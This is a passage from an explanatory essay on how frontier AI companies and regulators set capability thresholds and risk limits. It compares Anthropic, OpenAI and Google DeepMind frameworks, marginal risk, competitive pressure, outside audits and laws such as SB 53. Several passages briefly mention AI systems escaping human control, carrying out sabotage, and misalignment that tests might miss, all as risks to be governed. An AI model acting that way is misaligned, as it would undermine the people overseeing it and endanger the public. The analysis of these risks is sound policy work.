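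In 2024 Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung advised companies to derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which state a probability and severity of harm. An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. Its analysts think that 200 groups a year would like to carry out such an attack, and that expert coaching from a model would raise each group's chance of success from 1 in a million to 10 in a million. The added chance is about

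200 × 9/1,000,000 = 0.0018

or 1 in 560 a year, which is 180 times the limit. The company should therefore treat coaching of that quality as a capability threshold, and its safeguards would have to stop all but about 1 in 180 of the groups.

The estimates of the number of groups and their chances of success could each be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Koessler and colleagues therefore wanted companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on capability tests, rather than decide on a model by comparing a risk estimate with a limit. Risk thresholds could play a more direct part if risk estimates became more reliable. Koessler and colleagues thought regulators should ultimately set the risk thresholds.

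Since then, researchers have built better models of cyberattacks and biological misuse, though not of extinction. Capabilities have become harder to measure. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote of its model Claude Opus 4.6 that confidently ruling out one threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

That threshold concerns AI that does AI research. Anthropic now considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly helps to double the rate at which AI improves. Doubling means making two years of progress in one. For example, if the effective computing power behind AI models normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July, and acknowledges that the threshold "has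 proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July wording, progress at the usual speed does not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI's help.

Outsiders have found the threshold hard to apply too. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, Anthropic had published its view that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. The threshold now depends on a forecast, although capability thresholds were supposed to spare companies from relying on uncertain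 predictions.

### What the companies count as acceptable

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, came close to setting an upper limit on risk. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy matched levels of capability with the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and that Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 to separate what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

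Those recommendations call for "a strong argument" that a particular harm will not happen, such as an AI system carrying out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, rather than listing required safeguards. Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report that explains whether the risks "are justified by corresponding benefits". This resembles the principle of justification in radiation protection, with a regular review added. But there is no level of risk above which benefits stop counting. The chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, and their company stands to gain from a release.

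Anthropic's firmest promises depend on what its competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the AI research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until it at least matches their safety. Neither promise covers a close race in which one rival is careless, which is when a limit would matter most. In that case, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider" pausing.

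Anthropic has since gone further than those promises clearly require. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Amodei called the company's latest measures voluntary and unilateral in the essay announcing them, so Anthropic can also reverse them. A pause in general release doesn't by itself stop a company from using its models internally, where much of the danger from automated AI research would arise.

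OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model has "High" capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and "Critical" capability if it could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a High model, and during development of a Critical one. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach.

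"Sufficiently" minimizing a risk can require less than ALARP does. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promises stronger requirements for what counts as sufficient, but a company can still stop once it judges a risk small enough, even if the next precaution would cost so little that ALARP would require it. The test itself covers only risk, so a model's benefits cannot offset it.

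OpenAI's framework also allows it to lower its requirements in response to a rival, provided that it confirms what the rival has done, judges that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change publicly and remains more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with a "critical risk" if another laboratory had already released a similar one.

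Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise starts from capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without extra precautions. When Google DeepMind announced the previous version in September 2025, it spoke of reducing risks to "manageable levels". The framework complements Google's AI Principles, which favour AI whose likely benefits "substantially outweigh" its foreseeable risks. A large enough benefit could meet this demanding standard at any level of risk. Google DeepMind also warned in 2025 that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

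### Marginal risk

Competitor clauses usually depend on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to a baseline that includes rivals' models. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's model, withholding a new one may protect nobody. Marginal risk is the right measure for a company that wants to know what difference its own decision makes.

The trouble comes when the baseline moves. Suppose that four companies each release four models a year, and that the yearly chance of a terrorist attack with mass casualties starts at 1 in 10,000. Each company compares its new model with those already available and finds that it raises the chance by only a twentieth of its current level. After three years and 48 releases, the chance is

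1/10,000 × 1.05⁴⁸ ≈ 1 in 960

which is more than ten times where it began. Every company could truthfully report that none of its models had made much difference, because each release became part of the baseline for the next.

A fixed baseline avoids this problem. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic compares what a team could do with its model with what the team could have done otherwise. It suggests using a world with only the best models of 2023 as the comparison. If all four companies in the example measured from the same early date, each would see the whole tenfold increase.

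Marginal risk also works better for assessing misuse than loss of control. A terrorist needs only one helpful model, so a second one with the same abilities adds little risk. But if two companies each build an AI that might escape human control, the second adds its own chance of escaping, which the first does not reduce.

Anthropic's policy guards against some of these problems. If the company relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead while the industry-wide risk is high, it must publish what it knows about competitors, how this affected its judgement, what benefits it expects and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument is a major part of the justification, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, must both approve. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model's absolute risk is significant, even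 if the model adds little to the risk from other developers. The public would therefore learn that the total risk was rising, but these rules would not stop it from rising.

### Why competition makes precautions look impracticable

Competition affects both the cost and the safety benefit in an ALARP calculation. Suppose a safeguard would lower the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people by 1 in 1,000, preventing 100 deaths a year on average. If preventing a death is valued at £2 million and the disproportion factor is 10, a company should spend up to £2 billion a year on the safeguard. The safeguard slows releases, which would cost a company without competitors £1 billion a year, so that company would have to adopt it.

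But if a rival does without the safeguard, impatient customers leave for the rival, and the safeguard's cost to the company rises to £3 billion. Half of the attackers also switch to the rival's model, so the safeguard prevents only 50 deaths and the spending limit falls to £1 billion. The company can now call the same safeguard grossly disproportionate, and so can its rival. If both had to adopt it, neither would lose customers to the other and attackers couldn't avoid it by switching models, so the safeguard would again be well worth its cost.

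Anthropic gives much the same reason for dropping its unconditional promise. It argues in its policy that if one developer paused and others carried on, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its chance to do safety research. That may be true, but it supports a common rule at least as much as a looser company policy. British industry already has such a rule. A chemical company can't justify skipping a precaution by pointing to a competitor that skips it, because both have the same legal duty.

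### Who checks the companies

Anthropic let METR's reviewers read a private version of its August Risk Report and other confidential data, but it could remove non-public information from what they published. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative, to keep it from speeding up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

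The policy requires an outside review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for one. Anthropic picks the reviewers, with the trust's approval, and they must have no financial interest in the company. The reviewers can publish their disagreements but can't prevent a release, whereas the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can refuse permission to start a reactor.

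At OpenAI, an internal safety group advises the company's leaders, who make the decisions and are overseen by a board committee. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* was positive about the new capability levels and stricter security, but described the governance section as thin. It found that the framework still relied on internal judgement, with limited accountability to anyone outside the company.

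### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Companies can show they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they determine its systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, the company must add safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model.

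This is the closest thing to an upper limit in any current AI law, but developers decide where to set it. For each main type of risk, they define measurable tiers based on capabilities and must allow a margin of safety. They may also add estimates of probability to the tiers. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets the EU and Californian rules. The framework has a section on deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable, with tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

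California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe the thresholds at which the developer thinks a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. HSE's societal limit uses nearly the same size of accident but also sets a maximum frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year, which SB 53 does not. Developers can be fined for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less.

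New York legislators originally went further, passing a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. That ban would have let a court judge the risk for itself. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The amended version, due to take effect in January 2027, drops the ban and relies on published frameworks and prompt incident reports.

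The American government has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published an accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The accord, called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, sets out a four-point plan built around internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). It also provides for oversight by company boards and leaves room for later legislation (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026).

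Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, was more favorable to this path to self-regulation but thought it left other governance questions unanswered. Independent audits are a real improvement on companies assessing themselves. But without an agreed limit, an auditor can check only whether a company's controls work as it claims, not whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

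In Britain, HSE applies its existing approach to AI at work. It expects employers to assess any use of AI that affects health and safety and to reduce the risks, including those from cyberattacks, so far as is reasonably practicable. A factory that uses AI to steer forklift trucks therefore has the full ALARP duty. HSE has set no limit for the catastrophic risks of frontier models. The 1974 Act also requires employers to protect the public from their work, so a lawyer might argue that it already covers an AI laboratory in London, although the Act was not written to address catastrophic AI risk.

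| | Legal force | Who sets the level of risk |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | The developer, which may not proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | The law fixes a size of harm; the developer sets its own thresholds |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | The developer, in its published framework |
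| Joint Commitment | None | Nobody; it relies on companies' controls and audits |
| HSE's approach to AI at work | Binding | HSE's general guidelines and the ALARP duty; no figure specific to AI |

Amodei proposes a US law that would go further, with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement entirely, and measures to pace frontier AI development. The speed limits would set a ceiling, but on the rate of progress rather than on risk, so someone would still have to judge what rate was safe enough.

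### Outside ratings and the companies' defence

Outside assessors have criticised the lack of numerical risk limits. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices already in use among the twelve would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies had defined a quantitative risk tolerance or said what capabilities would make them stop development.

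The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, also grades the leading companies. In its December 2025 index, none got better than a D for "existential safety", which covers their plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Both assessments came before Anthropic and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks in 2026. The revisions added more reporting and some stricter security, but not the numerical tolerance that SaferAI looked for.

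Developers reply that fixed numbers would be premature. Anthropic says that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will be enough, and that fixed lists of safeguards proved too rigid. Its 2023 policy did include a number. It required a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning before a sixfold increase in effective computing power could take a model past a threshold. A year later the company dropped the requirement, having found that some of its tests had not been designed to establish the buffer and that nobody could predict confidently how much a model's abilities would change over that range. The Oxford-led *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a lack of scientific consensus, which gives the developers' argument some support.

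But the buffer was a technical prediction, whereas an upper limit is mainly a judgement about what risk people should have to bear. HSE based its limits on risks that people already lived with, without waiting for perfect accident models. An AI company could set a limit the same way while admitting that it can't reliably show it meets it. The American nuclear regulator did something similar when it published safety goals but refused to use them to license plants.

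Readers could at least compare the company's conclusions with a published limit, if there were one. In its headings, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls the expected harm from known misalignment "low" and rates it "very unlikely" that the company's tests have missed severe, pervasive misalignment. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for any probability up to 10%, while a nuclear engineer might reserve it for one in a million. If the outcome were extinction, a probability of one in a million would be a hundred times below HSE's limit for a member of the public, while 10% would be a thousand times above it.
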